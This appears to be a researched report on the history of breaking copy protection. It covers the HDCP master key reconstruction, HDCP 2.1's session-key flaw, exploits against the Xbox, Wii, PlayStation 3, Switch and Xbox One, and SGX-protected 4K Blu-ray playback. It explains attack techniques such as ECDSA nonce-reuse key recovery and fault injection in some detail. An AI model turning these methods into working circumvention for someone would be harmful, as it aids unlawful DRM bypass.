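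"A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System" showed that an attacker could calculate the master key from the keys of 40 devices, provided that none of their selectors was a combination of the others. In the paper's simulations, 40 random devices met this condition about 30% of the time, 44 devices contained a suitable set 94% of the time, and 50 did so 99.9% of the time. Devices give out their selectors freely, so an attacker can check that he has a suitable set before he opens any of them. Once he has extracted the keys, the calculation takes seconds on a desktop computer.

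An attacker could get the keys by reverse-engineering forty video programs, breaking open forty devices, or becoming a licensee. DCP sold licensees 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, which works out to $64 for forty sets.

The weakness arose because HDCP's designers, to keep costs down, wanted it to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switching elements of a chip, and so avoided standard public-key cryptography. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure version would have needed fewer than 30,000. They recommended abandoning the scheme before television makers had adopted it. The US Federal Communications Commission nevertheless approved HDCP in 2004 for protecting digital outputs, and in 2005 the European electronics industry made it a condition of the "HD ready" label. Five years after the paper by Crosby and colleagues, Ed Felten wrote in CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*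 that, as far as he could tell, the paper had not changed Hollywood's plans at all.

### September 2010

On 13 September 2010, someone posted the HDCP master key on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, with instructions for turning it into device keys and a request to copy the text elsewhere. The key is a table of 1,600 numbers that takes up about 11 kilobytes.

Intel confirmed three days later that the master key was real. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop told Fox News that the company had tested it and that keys derived from it worked with the keys Intel's own system produced.

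Mastis (2010), in *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*, reported the same day that Waldrop also said Intel believed somebody had generated the key by computer and no insider had leaked it. Intel had an obvious interest in that explanation, and it told other reporters that it was still investigating. According to TechSpot, Intel didn't know who had posted the key or how they had got it.

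### Leak or calculation?

By January 2011 there was good evidence that an outsider could have recovered the master key. Robert Johnson, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, and two colleagues at Stony Brook University reported extracting the private keys from 41 monitors and using them to rebuild the master key. This showed that the attack worked on real products, but not that the person on Pastebin had used it.

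In December 2024, fourteen years after the key became public, segher and Wanda (2024) said in *The Master Key*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany, that they and a colleague known as bushing had calculated and posted it. They began with firmware updates, the files manufacturers publish to update a device's built-in software. Some contained a complete set of HDCP keys, but the group found only seven to nine sets. They considered buying many Mac laptops, but could not easily get the keys out of them.

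Wanda had been studying Nvidia graphics cards for an open-source driver project. The type of card they chose stored its encrypted HDCP keys on a small memory chip. When the card started up, a security processor decrypted the keys using a secret built into the graphics chip and passed them to the display circuits. Software could not read the built-in secret, but could copy it between the processor's protected registers and combine it with other values.

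This let the attackers extract the secret one bit at a time. The processor would run privileged code only if the software also supplied the correct authentication code for it, a number used to verify the code's origin. The attackers took a genuine piece of Nvidia code whose authentication code they knew, mixed one bit of the secret into that authentication code, and tried to run the program. It ran if the bit was 0, because the authentication code was unchanged, and failed if the bit was 1. Repeating this for each bit recovered a 128-bit secret in 128 attempts.

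Nvidia had built the same secrets into every chip, so this was a class break, and the attackers could then decrypt the HDCP keys of any card in the family. They say that bushing ordered about 45 cards from an online shop and that they made money when they returned them. Nvidia had already fixed the flaws in a later generation of the processor, so the method worked only on one low-end graphics chip and two motherboard chipsets.

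The account is self-reported, but there are two reasons to believe it. Forty-five cards is close to the number recommended based on the 2001 simulations. One of the speakers, segher, also has relevant experience as a member of the console-hacking group fail0verflow who worked out how to derive the PlayStation 3's private keys.

Every selector has exactly twenty ones, so no combination of selectors isolates a single row, and many slightly different tables produce identical device keys. The speakers say they filled the undetermined parts of the table with random numbers so that nobody could work out which cards they had used, and they give the random number generator's starting value. If somebody repeated the procedure and got the same digits, that would be very strong evidence for their account.

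This may also explain Intel's confidence in 2010. An insider would presumably have leaked the original table. A reconstructed table would differ from it in the undetermined parts, and Intel could have seen this by comparing the two. Reconstruction from device keys seems much more likely than a leak, for which no positive evidence has come out. If so, a few carelessly made products, among those of several hundred licensees, exposed the master key.

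### Why revocation stopped working

Once the table was public, revoking a selector achieved nothing, because anyone could switch to a new one. A selector is a string of 40 bits, 20 of them ones, so there are about 138 billion, and DCP could not block them all without also cutting off its customers. Crosby and colleagues had already described a simpler trick, in which a rogue screen answers each player with the player's own selector. Players do not check for this, and DCP can't revoke that selector without revoking the player.

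The encryption also failed, because someone tapping the cable can see both selectors during the handshake and use the table to calculate the shared key without owning either device. Felten concluded in CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that HDCP was "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". DCP could not issue a new table for version 1, because devices with keys from the new table would not have worked with the equipment already in people's homes.

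### Licences and lawsuits instead of secrecy

Intel said publicly that the leak would change little. Waldrop argued that a pirate would have to make a chip and build it into a product, which would be expensive, and that Intel could take legal action against anyone who did. According to TechSpot, an Intel spokesperson told CNET that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP. Exploiting the leak seemed to require manufacturing hardware, whereas DeCSS had been a program that anyone could download.

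Several readers of Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) doubted that using the key would require a custom chip. They pointed to FPGAs, off-the-shelf chips that a buyer can configure to act as almost any circuit, and one thought a suitable card would cost $300 to $500. They were right that custom silicon was unnecessary. In 2011 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described a working device in bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* and began selling the device.

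Huang's box sits between a player and a television. It reads the selectors as they pass, calculates the shared key from the master key, and replaces chosen pixels with its own correctly encrypted ones, so the viewer can see, for example, a stream of tweets across a political debate. The television cannot detect the change because HDCP does not check whether the picture has been altered. A strict check would keep rejecting the signal, since cheap cables often garble a few bits.

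The box never decrypts the film. Huang argued that the DMCA therefore did not apply to it, and that a legitimate commercial use made it harder to treat the master key purely as a piracy tool. One of his readers remarked that anyone who could set up the box could also make it record the video. That is probably true, but the same could be said of most general-purpose hardware.

The key was of little use for ordinary film copying. A two-hour high-definition film at 24 frames a second comes to about a terabyte when it leaves the player uncompressed. The compressed version on the disc was far smaller, and AACS had already failed to protect it. HDCP mattered more for material that had not come out on disc, such as cable television and, later, streaming.

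Boxes that removed HDCP were also on sale before the master key became public. Engadget's *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently* (2010) mentioned that two of them, the HDfury2 and the DVIMAGIC, had been around for a while. Such boxes could use the decryption chips that manufacturers legitimately put in televisions. About two years later, Warner Bros. and Intel sued the parent company of the retailer AVADirect over HDMI converters, among other products. Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* assumed that these relied on the master key, but they may not have needed it.

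### Version 2

DCP had released HDCP 2.0 in October 2008, almost two years before the leak. It kept version 1's licensor and revocation system but replaced the cryptography with two standard public algorithms, RSA and AES, the latter also used by AACS. Each receiver has its own RSA key pair and a certificate signed by DCP, and the player sends it a random secret that only that receiver can decrypt. The receivers' keys are not derived from a shared table, so an attacker who extracts the keys of forty televisions can impersonate only those forty. To forge new ones, he would need DCP's signing key, which no television contains.

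HDCP 2.1 used standard algorithms, but DCP made a mistake in how it combined them. In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that an attacker could recover the secret that protects a session, as he explained in *Reposted* on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. To save time on later connections, a television sends the player an encrypted copy of this secret to store. It encrypts the secret with a pad, a string of bits in which each 1 flips the corresponding bit of the secret. If the secret is 0110 and the pad is 1010, the result is 1100.

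Applying the same pad again reverses the encryption. An attacker could record the encrypted copy, open his own connection to the television, and submit 1100 as if it were a fresh secret. The television would encrypt it with the same pad and send back 0110, the original secret. Version 2.2, from October 2012, fixed this by having the television contribute its own random number, which changes the pad. Televisions with older versions remained a weak point, so DCP let studios mark their most valuable material to stop players from sending it to anything older than 2.2.

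HDCP 2.2 protected 4K video when copies from Netflix and Amazon leaked in 2015. On 31 December that year, Digital Content Protection (DCP) and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese maker of HDFury boxes. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) described HDCP 2.2 as the only widely adopted protection for ultra-high-definition video on its way to a screen. According to TechRaptor, many people blamed LegendSky for the leaks. But LegendSky did not release the HDFury Integral, the model at the centre of the complaint, until November. A 4K episode of *Breaking Bad*, apparently captured from an HDMI cable, was already circulating in August, so some other device must have made that copy.

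LegendSky argued that its box did not remove HDCP but converted it to an older version, which it said the DMCA allowed. Technically, this differed little from removing it, since the master key for version 1 had been on the internet for five years. The complaint also quoted LegendSky's own website, where the company advertised output with no encryption and conceded that a box removing HDCP is illegal "to the letter of the law". LegendSky countersued for defamation, and the parties settled in the spring of 2016. TorrentFreak (2016) described the rightsholders as the losing side. A month later Ace Deal, a small Californian shop that sold similar boxes, admitted violating the DMCA and agreed to pay $5.2 million (Engadget, *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million*, 2016).

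The law seems to have worked well against American shops and much less well against a manufacturer in China. It could do very little about a person who buys one box and captures one film.

DCP's most recent revision of HDCP for HDMI, version 2.3, dates from February 2018. No one is publicly known to have obtained the signing key or found a way to forge receivers for version 2.2 or later. Boxes that strip the newer versions may contain a licensed receiver chip with genuine keys, which a player would treat as an ordinary television, rather than break the cryptography. DCP could still revoke those keys once it identified them, which it can no longer usefully do in version 1.

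### The three dates

The date of the first retail sale is unclear for both versions, so the intervals below run from the release of each specification and overstate how long the protection lasted on products.

| | HDCP 1.x | HDCP 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Specification released | 17 February 2000 | 23 October 2008 |
| First public demonstration | 9 May 2001 (Crosby's note), about 15 months | August 2012 (Green, version 2.1), 3 years 10 months |
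| First tool others could use | stripping boxes, on sale before September 2010 | by 4 November 2015 (HDFury Integral), 7 years |
| First break the maker could not undo | 13 September 2010, about 10 years 7 months | none known for version 2.2 or later |

Nine years and four months passed between Crosby's note and the published master key. The mathematics was public the whole time, and Ferguson estimated that the work would take two weeks, so the delay is weak evidence of HDCP's strength. People who wanted films could copy the discs more easily than they could break HDCP, and two of the researchers who understood the flaw best had legal reasons not to pursue it. In a personal statement attached to the slides of the 2001 talk, Crosby wrote that he did not want "to be smited by angry gods" and did not expect to analyse any more such schemes unless the DMCA changed.

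## How long did game consoles hold out against their owners?

Unlike a copied film, a copied game is useless until its owner alters a console to accept it, so a console maker only has to keep most of its customers from doing that. Makers have a strong reason to try, because they have often sold consoles below cost and earned the money back on games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), notes from an industry conference, describes piracy as a possible threat to a company's existence and gives Sega as the example.

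Owners have attacked consoles mainly by fooling the disc drive into accepting copied discs or by making the console run programs that its maker has not signed. Running unsigned programs gives owners control of the machine and usually lets them play copied games as well. This section therefore dates each console's defeat from when owners could first run unsigned programs, and mentions disc-drive attacks where they came much earlier.

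### Original Xbox: a secret read from an internal bus

Microsoft began selling the Xbox on 15 November 2001. The company was in a hurry, so it built the console much like an ordinary PC. The console stored its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a flash memory chip that an owner could replace or rewrite. It therefore needed to check the flash contents with code that the owner could not replace.

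The processor would have been the best place for that code, but then Microsoft could not have used cheap standard processors, according to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005). Microsoft instead put the 512 bytes of code into the southbridge, a chip that connects the processor to slower parts such as the hard disk. Each time the console started, the code and a 128-bit key for decrypting the next program travelled unencrypted over the circuit board to the processor. Steil, who worked on the Xbox Linux Project, writes that a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could eavesdrop on such a fast connection.

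Andrew Huang, who later built the HDCP box, was then a PhD student at MIT. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 26 May 2002) describes how he did it. He considered opening the southbridge and reading the code under an electron microscope, but that would have been slow and expensive. Instead he tapped the connection, which had only ten signals, laid out in straight lines on the board. A commercial analyser for it cost more than $25,000, so he had a small adapter board made for $33, shaped its edge with a belt sander and soldered it to the wiring. He recorded the traffic with a programmable chip of a kind that cost about $50. The recording did not show where the key began, so he tried each run of 16 bytes as the key until the flash decrypted into something sensible.

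Every Xbox held the same key, so this was a class break. The start-up code also failed to detect tampering because it checked only the last four bytes of the decrypted program. That check would have worked if changing one byte garbled all the bytes after it, but RC4, the cipher Microsoft used, decrypts each byte separately. A hacker could therefore change the middle of the program without affecting the last four bytes. Companies soon sold modchips, small add-on circuits that supplied an altered kernel at start-up, and some versions needed no soldering.

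The flash chip also contained a version of the start-up code with the wrong cipher and key. Huang thought it was a clever decoy, but Steil says it was an old version that Microsoft's tools had included by accident. Steil is probably right, because the code helped Huang, who used it as a template for piecing together the real code.

Microsoft scrapped thousands of southbridges and made new ones with a different key and an extra check. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new secret two weeks after the revised consoles appeared, by grounding one pin of the processor so that it started at an address in flash memory that the group controlled. The new check relied on a small cipher called TEA, and the group learned from a textbook by Bruce Schneier that flipping two particular bits of a 32-bit word left the cipher's result unchanged.

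Owners could also get in through software. Several games copied the player's name from a saved game without checking its length, so an overlong name could overwrite memory and start the attacker's program. Games ran with full control of the machine, so the attacker's program did too. The Linux group had a working exploit in January 2003 and released it in July, after Microsoft had ignored its offers to cooperate. The group also found a flaw in how the console's start menu loaded fonts. Microsoft blacklisted the old menu, and then a second program with the same flaw. It did not blacklist a third, because online games already on sale ran that program every time they started and would have stopped working.

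### Wii: a signature check that stopped too early

Nintendo launched the Wii on 19 November 2006. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) gives the time to the Wii's first hack as one month. This presumably refers to chips that made the disc drive accept copied games without affecting the rest of the system. The authors belonged to the hacking group fail0verflow, two of whose members later said they had rebuilt the HDCP master key.

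The group first broke in through the Wii's mode for running older GameCube games, in which a game could access only part of the memory. By touching tweezers to certain contacts on the board, the hackers gave the game access to other parts of memory, which still held secret keys. They demonstrated this at the end of December 2007. With the keys, they could decrypt Nintendo's software and read how it checked signatures.

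To check a program, the Wii computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's contents. It then applies Nintendo's public key to the program's signature, which should produce the same hash. Nintendo's programmers compared the two hashes with a function meant for text. That function stops comparing when it reaches a byte with the value zero, which marks the end of text in the programming language they used.

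An attacker can therefore submit a signature made entirely of zeros, which Nintendo's RSA method turns into a hash of zeros. The attacker then changes unimportant bytes in the program until its real hash also begins with a zero byte, which takes about 256 attempts on average. The comparison function finds a zero at the start of both hashes, treats them as two empty pieces of text, and reports a match. *Console Hacking 2013* (comex, marcan42 and svenpeter42, 2013) adds that the Wii checked signatures when it installed software but not when it ran it, so a forged program had to pass only once.

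In February 2008 the group released the Twilight Hack, a doctored saved game for a *Zelda* title that let anyone with a memory card run unsigned programs. Nintendo corrected the signature check in software updates. But the same mistake was in a start-up program that Nintendo could correct only in new units, because the chip held a fixed hash of it. By May 2009 hobbyists could install BootMii, a program that took control before Nintendo's own software loaded. In 2010 bushing and colleagues estimated that 30 million of 73 million Wiis had the faulty start-up program.

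Its successor, the Wii U, had better signature checks but included a mode that imitated a Wii. comex and colleagues used this mode to overwrite a program after the processor had verified it. They then got the processor's keys by sending it reset signals that were slightly too short, which made it run erratically without properly restarting. Their slides date the key extraction to day 11, presumably counting from launch.

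### Xbox 360: a hypervisor flaw, then the reset glitch

Microsoft applied lessons from the first Xbox to the Xbox 360, which went on sale on 22 November 2005. The processor now had its own start-up code and keys, and it encrypted the contents of memory. Games and the operating system ran above a hypervisor, a small program that controlled what they could do. Some updates also burned tiny fuses in the processor to stop the console from going back to an older version of its software.

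Microsoft had protected the Xbox 360's disc drive less well. By mid-2006 hackers had rewritten its firmware to report copied discs as genuine. The hypervisor still blocked any modified program, so owners could play copied games but did not control the console.

An update in late 2006 introduced a flaw in the hypervisor. Programs ask the hypervisor for services by number. The hypervisor checked only the lower half of the number against the list of valid services, but used the whole number to find the code to run. An attacker could choose the upper half so that the hypervisor jumped to the attacker's own code.

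The attacker first needed a way to write to memory, and he got it from the game *King Kong*. Microsoft had not required signatures on the game's graphics files, and graphics programs can write to memory. A console with the altered disc drive would accept a disc containing a changed file. An anonymous hacker demonstrated this publicly at the end of December 2006, about 13 months after launch. Microsoft had closed the hole by 9 January 2007.

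In August 2009, hackers found a way to exploit the old flaw again. A start-up mode left over from manufacturing would make many consoles load the faulty 2006 version. The hackers then soldered wires to the graphics chip's test connections, which let them aim a memory transfer at the address they needed. This was the first method that many owners used. Microsoft blocked it with another update, so it then worked only on consoles without that update.

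In August 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, published the reset glitch, an attack on the Xbox 360 that needed no software flaw. An added chip slowed the processor and sent it a very short reset pulse just as a start-up program compared two hashes. The pulse was too short to restart the processor, but it could make the comparison report a match. About one attempt in four succeeded, and the chip retried until the console started, usually within a minute. Microsoft changed the start-up programs to make the timing harder, but hackers adapted, and it could not remove the processor's weakness to short pulses from consoles already sold. By then those covered about five years and nine months of production.

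### PlayStation 3: the repeated random number

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in Japan on 11 November 2006 and let owners install Linux on it. The hypervisor kept Linux away from the graphics hardware and from Sony's own software. Nobody publicly broke the console for more than three years. bushing and colleagues thought the official Linux option was a large part of the reason, since Linux users had no need to attack the console. They noted that it was broken about 12 months after Sony released a slimmer model without Linux.

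In January 2010, the American hacker George Hotz, known as geohot, announced an attack on the PlayStation 3. The console's hypervisor keeps a table of which parts of memory each system may use. Hotz's program, running under Linux, requested some memory and then released it. While the hypervisor was deleting the table entries for that memory, he sent an electrical pulse into the memory wiring, which stopped one of the deletions from reaching memory. Linux could therefore still write to a region that the hypervisor considered free. Hotz then had the hypervisor create new tables until it put one in that region. Linux could now edit that table to give itself access to everything, including the hypervisor.

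This took soldering and custom electronics, and it did not let anyone play copied games. Sony removed Linux from the older consoles anyway with an update in April 2010, which annoyed many people who had bought one to run Linux.

In August 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak went on sale for the PlayStation 3. It imitated a hub with several other devices connecting and disconnecting. The descriptions these simulated devices sent caused the console to overwrite part of its memory, including a pointer to the code it would run next. The attacker's program then ran inside the kernel. The hypervisor was still intact, but it did not check whether the kernel or games were genuine, so owners could patch the kernel and run copied games from the hard disk. Cheap clones of the device soon appeared.

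Sony fixed that hole with an update. Hackers then extracted the key that Sony's repair centres used to put a console into service mode. With that key and a leaked service program, they could reinstall the older, vulnerable software.

On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow presented its results on the PlayStation 3. The console did its most sensitive work in an isolated part of the processor, where programs called loaders decrypted and checked everything else. One loader began by copying in a list of programs that Sony had revoked. It read the list's length from the list itself, so an attacker who supplied an overlong list could overwrite the loader's code. The group used this flaw to get the loader's decryption keys.

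The group still needed Sony's private key to sign its own programs. Sony used a standard signature method called ECDSA, in which each signature consists of two numbers, R and S. The signer computes them from the private key k, the hash e of the program, and a random number m that should be new every time. R depends only on m, and S is (e + kR)/m. The group could tell that Sony had used the same m for every signature because R was always the same.

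Suppose that two programs have the hashes e₁ and e₂, and their signatures have the second numbers S₁ and S₂. Then:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/m, so m = (e₁ − e₂)/(S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁)/R

The unknown kR cancels out in the first line, leaving only public values on the right-hand side. The second line then gives the private key. Real ECDSA uses arithmetic that wraps round at a very large number, but small whole numbers show that the method works. If k = 7, m = 2 and R = 4, a program with the hash 6 gets S = (6 + 28)/2 = 17, and one with the hash 10 gets S = (10 + 28)/2 = 19. An attacker who sees only the hashes and the signatures computes m = (10 − 6)/(19 − 17) = 2 and k = (2 × 17 − 6)/4 = 7.

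Anyone could now sign programs as Sony, and a console could not distinguish them from Sony's own. Sony could not make consoles stop trusting the key, because metldr, the program that checks the loaders, was one of two in the start-up sequence that Sony could neither update nor revoke, according to the list published by bushing and colleagues. Sony could issue corrected loaders, but metldr would still accept the old faulty ones, whose signatures were genuine, and any new ones that a hacker had signed.

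In January 2011 Sony issued an update with new keys and extra checks in the layers it could still change. Consoles with the update were much harder to alter. Hobbyists got around it on older models by connecting a hardware programmer directly to the flash memory and rewriting it. Sony corrected metldr in later production runs.

### Nintendo Switch: a flaw in a chip from Nvidia

Nintendo launched the Switch on 3 March 2017 with the Tegra X1, a standard processor that Nvidia also sold for tablets and set-top boxes. In December 2017, hackers showed that they could take over the kernel on one version of Nintendo's software, through a flaw that Nintendo could fix with an update.

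The flaw published on 23 April 2018 was in the Tegra's boot ROM. Katherine Temkin and the ReSwitched group had found it and reported it to Nvidia and Nintendo, and fail0verflow had found it independently. Both groups had planned to wait, but published after someone else leaked the details.

The Tegra has a recovery mode that lets a factory or repair shop send it a program over USB. It runs only programs with the right signature, but before checking the signature it also answers routine USB requests, such as one for its status. The connected computer specifies how many bytes it wants back. A genuine status reply is two bytes long, but the boot ROM copied as many bytes as the computer requested, up to 65,535, into a space that was much too small.

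The extra bytes overflowed into the stack, the area of memory where the processor stores the address of the instruction to return to after a task. The attacker had already sent his own data to the memory the boot ROM was copying from, so that data replaced the return address. When the task ended, the processor ran his program instead of returning to the boot ROM, so it never reached the signature check.

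To start recovery mode, the owner had to hold down buttons while grounding a contact on the right-hand controller's rail, which could be done with a bent piece of wire. The attack left no permanent change, so the owner had to repeat it after every full shutdown, but a small USB device or a phone could do this in seconds.

Nvidia could correct mistakes in the boot ROM by burning small patches into fuses on the chip, but only in the factory. Switch consoles sold from about the middle of 2018 had the correction. Nintendo had already sold nearly 18 million without it by the end of March 2018, though it still banned altered consoles from its online services.

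The protection on the corrected consoles eventually failed too. In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter sold a modchip that used fault injection against those consoles and the newer models. The United States charged three people connected with the group that October, but similar chips from other sources continued to circulate.

### Xbox One: twelve years and two voltage faults

Microsoft launched the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Tony Chen, who had moved to Xbox security in 2011 (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*), worked with the chip maker AMD on the console's main processor. In the abstract of his 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, while the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years. He was right about the Xbox One, but the claim is doubtful for the PlayStation 4, because hackers had released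 an attack on its kernel in December 2017, and owners who had not updated their consoles were using it to play copied games.

The first Xbox had relied on the owner being unable to read the data passing between its chips. According to Chen, the Xbox One's designers assumed the owner could read and change anything in the flash memory, on the hard disk or in the main memory, so the main chip had to check or decrypt everything it read from them.

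Console makers also limited what an attacker gained from a break. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, explains that Microsoft signed and protected the applications, kernel, hypervisor and system firmware separately, and tied them to keys that changed between versions. Breaking one version would not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

A console maker can protect game sales by making each console cost more to alter than the games cost to buy, since owners who want free games will alter their consoles only if that saves them money. The console doesn't have to resist every attack. Chen's team could therefore accept an attack that needed a laboratory for every console, but not one that needed only a USB stick like PSJailbreak.

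The boot ROM was the one part Microsoft could not replace. It runs on a small security processor inside the main chip and contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code. Its defences include two different signature checks, disabled test connections and random delays that make it harder to time an attack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. A memory protection unit also stops the code from reading or running parts of memory it does not need.

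There was one earlier public break, at a higher level. In 2024 a researcher who goes by carrot_c4k3 released an attack on the kernel of the system that runs the console's apps. As the design more or less intended, the attack did not reach the part that runs games, and Microsoft fixed it with an update.

In March 2026, about 12 years and three months after the launch, Markus Gaasedelen showed Bliss, an attack on the boot ROM itself. He injected faults by briefly pulling down the security processor's supply voltage. He could not observe the processor directly, so he timed the faults by measuring its power use, its signals to other parts and the moments when it read its fuses.

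Gaasedelen used two faults in each start-up, because after only one the memory protection unit would have stopped whatever followed. The first made the processor skip the loop that switches on the memory protection. The second hit while the processor was copying the header of the next program from flash memory, and made it jump to an address taken from that header. The owner can write anything in the header, so Gaasedelen could make the address point to his own program. This happened before the boot ROM had checked any signature or derived any keys.

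Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one start-up in 10,000 once the timing was right. Finding the right timing took him runs of between about 100,000 and several million restarts. DonanımHaber's *“Kırılamaz” denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı*, a Turkish news report, gives the success rate as about one in a million, which may include some of this search. If each attempt took one second, an owner would wait nearly three hours on average at one in 10,000, but more than eleven days at one in a million.

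Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the attack an impressive feat. The attack gives full control of the console, including the hypervisor, and lets the attacker decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot fix the weakness with an update because it is in the chip and its fixed code.

The attack works only on the 2013 model, however. Pure Xbox (2026) reported that it does not work on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. Each console also needs several hardware modifications. To attack the supply voltage, someone normally has to open the case, remove some of the small capacitors that smooth the power supply, and solder on a microcontroller that produces the faults at the right moment. This requires good soldering skills, and developing the attack took far more expertise. Semiconductor Engineering judged that repeating the whole attack was beyond most development teams.

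That difficulty could fall. The reset glitch for the Xbox 360 also began with specialists, and became a cheap chip that a local repair shop could install. TechSpot mentioned speculation that somebody might make a similar chip for Bliss, but described no such product. Demand is probably lower now, because the console Bliss targets has had successors since 2020 and, as DonanımHaber noted, many of its games are also available on PCs.

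One altered console could still harm publishers if somebody wrote an Xbox One emulator for PCs. The console's owner could decrypt games and share them, and other people could then play them on PCs without altering a console.

### Current consoles

Hackers have broken into Sony's newer consoles mostly through software. They have published several attacks on the PlayStation 4's kernel since 2017, and Sony has fixed each one, so what owners can do depends largely on whether they have kept installing updates. The PlayStation 5 went on sale on 12 November 2020. Within a year, a security researcher had shown a retail unit with its hidden developer menu open but did not plan to release the method, according to a report that a reader linked under Schneier's 2021 post. A kernel attack on older versions of the console's software became public in October 2022. Later attacks also affected only particular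 versions, and no widely known method lets owners run whatever they like on any PlayStation 5 regardless of its software version.

The Xbox Series X and Series S, also from November 2020, have the best public record of resisting attacks among current consoles. The 2024 attack on the app system worked on them too, but Microsoft fixed the flaw. Nobody is known to have publicly broken the part that runs games. DonanımHaber reports that Bliss is not expected to work on them.

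### The three dates

| Console | First retail sale | First public demonstration | First tool others could use | First break the maker could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 15 November 2001 | 26 May 2002, 192 days | modchips, during 2002 | 26 May 2002, 192 days |
| Xbox 360 | 22 November 2005 | December 2006, 13 months | August 2009, 3 years 9 months | August 2011 (reset glitch), 5 years 9 months |
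| PlayStation 3 | 11 November 2006 | January 2010, 3 years 2 months | August 2010 (PSJailbreak), 3 years 9 months | 29 December 2010, 4 years 1 month |
| Wii | 19 November 2006 | December 2007, 13 months | February 2008 (Twilight Hack), 15 months | by May 2009 (BootMii), 2 years 6 months |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | 22 November 2013 | 2024 for apps only; March 2026 for the whole console, 12 years 3 months | 2024 for apps only; none reported for Bliss in March 2026 | March 2026 (Bliss), 12 years 3 months |
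| Switch | 3 March 2017 | December 2017, almost 10 months | by April 2018, under 14 months | 23 April 2018, 416 days |

bushing and colleagues gave shorter times for three of these consoles: four months for the Xbox, one for the Wii and 12 for the Xbox 360. They did not say which event they counted in each case. A publisher who cared only about copied games would also use earlier dates for the Wii and the Xbox 360, since their disc drives gave way within about a month and about half a year.

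Apart from the 2024 attack on apps, nobody is publicly known to have broken the Xbox One S, on sale since August 2016, or the One X, on sale since November 2017. Their protection has lasted at least ten years and almost nine years, respectively, and its full duration is not yet known.

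## Did Intel SGX protect 4K Blu-ray playback on PCs?

Microsoft could build the Xbox One's security into a chip of its own design, but the film studios have no such control over a PC, whose owner can choose the parts and run any software. Hobbyists had used that freedom to read the first AACS keys from the memory of player programs. 4K discs (Ultra HD Blu-ray) went on sale in early 2016 with a second version of AACS, and its licensor, AACS LA, required PC players to protect their secrets in hardware. In practice this meant SGX, the enclave technology Intel had built into its processors since 2015.

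Pirates were sharing a copy of a 4K disc by May 2017. The first published attack that could read practically any SGX enclave came more than a year later, in August 2018. Nobody publicly extracted keys from PowerDVD, the only licensed 4K player for PCs, until late 2022. So SGX was probably not the first part of the system to fail, though nobody has publicly explained where the pirates got their first keys.

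### Why PC players needed an enclave

CyberLink (2017), a Taiwanese software company, announced on 25 April that PowerDVD 17 could use SGX to play 4K discs on PCs with Intel's seventh-generation Core processors. It later told customers that it used SGX because the licence for software players required a "hardware enforced method" of protecting the video, and SGX was the only one available.

An enclave was meant to prevent the kind of leak that had exposed the version 1 keys. SGX trusts only the processor and a few enclaves signed by Intel, not the operating system or other programs, so a debugger cannot stop a production enclave and read its memory. Playback also required other hardware. The GNU Project's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom*, a page campaigning against the format, lists a certified disc drive, graphics built into the processor, and a screen and cable that support HDCP 2.2.

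AACS LA also stopped publishing the specification. muslix64 had worked from the public documents to break version 1, but companies that wanted to implement version 2 had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *Full AACSess*, the abstract of Batori's 2023 conference talk. The secrecy probably helped for a while. Slashdot reported in *Next-Gen Ultra HD Blu-Ray Discs Probably Won't Be Cracked For A While* that Fengtao, the maker of the copying program DVDFab, said in February 2016 that it would not try to break AACS 2.0.

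### How PowerDVD obtained its keys

The PC programs for version 1 came with their device keys inside them. PowerDVD's 4K mode instead downloads its keys after the PC proves that it has a genuine enclave. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues at Michigan, Purdue and other universities reverse-engineered the program and described each step of this process in *SoK*, a 2022 survey of SGX attacks.

When the user clicks "Play", PowerDVD looks for an encrypted key file on the PC. If there isn't one, it starts a small enclave that only fetches the keys. The processor produces a report that identifies this enclave by a hash of its code and by the company that signed it. Intel's quoting enclave then signs the report with an attestation key that Intel issued to that processor. The signed report is called a quote.

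PowerDVD sends the quote to CyberLink's server, which passes it to Intel to check. Intel confirms that the signature came from a real SGX processor and reports the processor's status. "Trusted" means the machine has every fix Intel requires for known flaws. "Group out of date" means the machine has a known vulnerability its owner has not patched.

If CyberLink accepts the answer, its server sends the keys, encrypted so that only the enclave that took part in the exchange should be able to read them. The enclave then re-encrypts them for storage on the hard disk, using a key that only CyberLink's enclaves on that processor can obtain. The download includes 253 device keys, the same number a version 1 player held for its part of the key tree.

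A larger enclave decrypts a disc in much the same steps as version 1. Its code is encrypted on the hard disk, and the key to that code is in the same download.

CyberLink's server never sees the customer's PC, only a signature, so the whole arrangement depends on the attestation key staying inside the processor.

### The first copied discs

On 4 May 2017, nine days after CyberLink's announcement, TNW's *Pirates may have cracked the code to 4K UHD torrents* reported that a copy of *The Smurfs 2* had appeared on a private file-sharing site. TechRadar's *Ultra HD Blu-rays have already been pirated and shared on torrent sites* gave the file's size as 53.3 gigabytes. The Ultra HD Blu-ray format was then about a year old.

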